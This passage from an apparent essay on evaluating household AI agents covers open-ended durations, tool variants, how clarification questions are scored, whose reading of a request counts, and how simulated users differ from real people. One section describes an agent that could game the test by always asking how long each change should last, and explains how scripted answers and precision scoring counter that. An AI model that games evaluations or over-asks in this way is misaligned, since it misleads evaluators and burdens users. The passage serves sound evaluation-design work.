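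If an agent fails a request with no stated end, a tester can add the end time and try again, as in "keep the fan on while I cook, which will be until 6:40". An agent that now passes can schedule an end but couldn't work out or detect when this task should end. If it still fails, the problem is probably in the scheduling. *AM-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by matching each run on an incomplete request with three runs on the complete version, using the same task, model and harness.

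One test replaces the usual tool for turning on a device with one that requires the agent to enter a duration. If this fixes the failure, the agent could probably tell how long the change should last, but nothing had prompted it to plan for that. The field must also accept "until someone changes it", or the agent will have to invent an end for "turn the fan on". Even with that option, the agent may default to an hour. Both requests in the pair have to run with the new tool, since it could fix one and break the other.

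In SentinelBench, Maldaner and colleagues compared the sleep tool with wait_for, which takes a condition and a maximum waiting time. With wait_for, GPT-5.4's overall success rate rose from 68% to 75%, and its success rate on tasks where the event never came rose from 70% to 95%. But on tasks where the agent had to keep opening pages or respond to events, the rate fell from 60% to 50%. When they extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the median cost per task was $4.65 with sleep and $0.48 with wait_for.

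A new tool can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to duration. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work in which the names, descriptions and order of tools affected which ones agents chose. The new tool should therefore keep the old name and position. The tester can try a version with an irrelevant required field, such as the room. If this version helps just as much, the agent may only have needed to slow down.

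### Agents that always ask

An agent could avoid every misreading by asking how long each change should last. To keep it from passing this way, a scripted user can answer questions about the clearly labelled requests with "do what you think I meant". The run then continues as before, and the program records the question separately.

For the disputed requests, however, the scripted user picks one of the readings at random and gives it if the agent asks. When there are two readings, an agent that asks and then ignores the answer will be wrong about half the time.

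*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses precision and recall to score how well an agent decides when to ask for clarification. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were about unclear requests, and recall is the share of unclear requests that the agent asked about. Suppose the test has 80 clear requests and 40 unclear ones.

| Agent | Asks about disputed requests | Asks about clear requests | Precision | Recall |
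|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 40 of 40 | 80 of 80 | 33% | 100% |
| Asks selectively | 30 of 40 | 8 of 80 | 79% | 75% |

If we measured only recall, the first agent would rank higher. *When and What to Ask* (2026) also reports how often a model answers clear requests directly. That rate would be 0% for the first agent and 90% for the second. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods could ask about vague instructions equally often but differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

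The question also has to address what is unclear in the request. Asking "Which fan?" doesn't help if the user has only one fan and the agent is unsure when to turn it off. *ClarEval* (2026) measures how many of the missing points an agent's questions cover. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that the agent repeats or that the request already answers.

### Whose reading counts

Ten labellers from one city may all interpret an instruction in a way that people elsewhere would dispute. In many Indian homes, people switch on the water heater shortly before a bath and switch it off afterwards. Someone there who says "turn on the water heater" probably wants it on temporarily. In a home with a tank that stays hot all day, the same words probably mean it should stay on.

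There is little direct evidence on how such expectations vary, but the people who speak to an agent affect its results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

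Labellers should therefore come from the places where people will use the agent, and the tester should look at each group's answers separately. If two groups each agree among themselves but give different answers, the tester can turn the request into a pair of test cases, which give the agent the same words in two homes and enough information to tell the homes apart.

Simulated users differ from people in other ways too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less often when something went wrong. A simulated user might say "turn the fan on until 6:40, please" when a person would just say "fan on", so the agent would never face the hard part of the task. A simulated user may also be biased towards one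 agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that four sets of tests for simulated users all missed this bias, although it changed the agents' scores and rankings.

Fixed scripts avoid most of this, because every agent gets the same words and the same cancellation. But the test designers who write the scripts may phrase things more carefully than people who are cooking. A tester could show twenty people each scene without the request, ask what they would say to the agent, and use their words.
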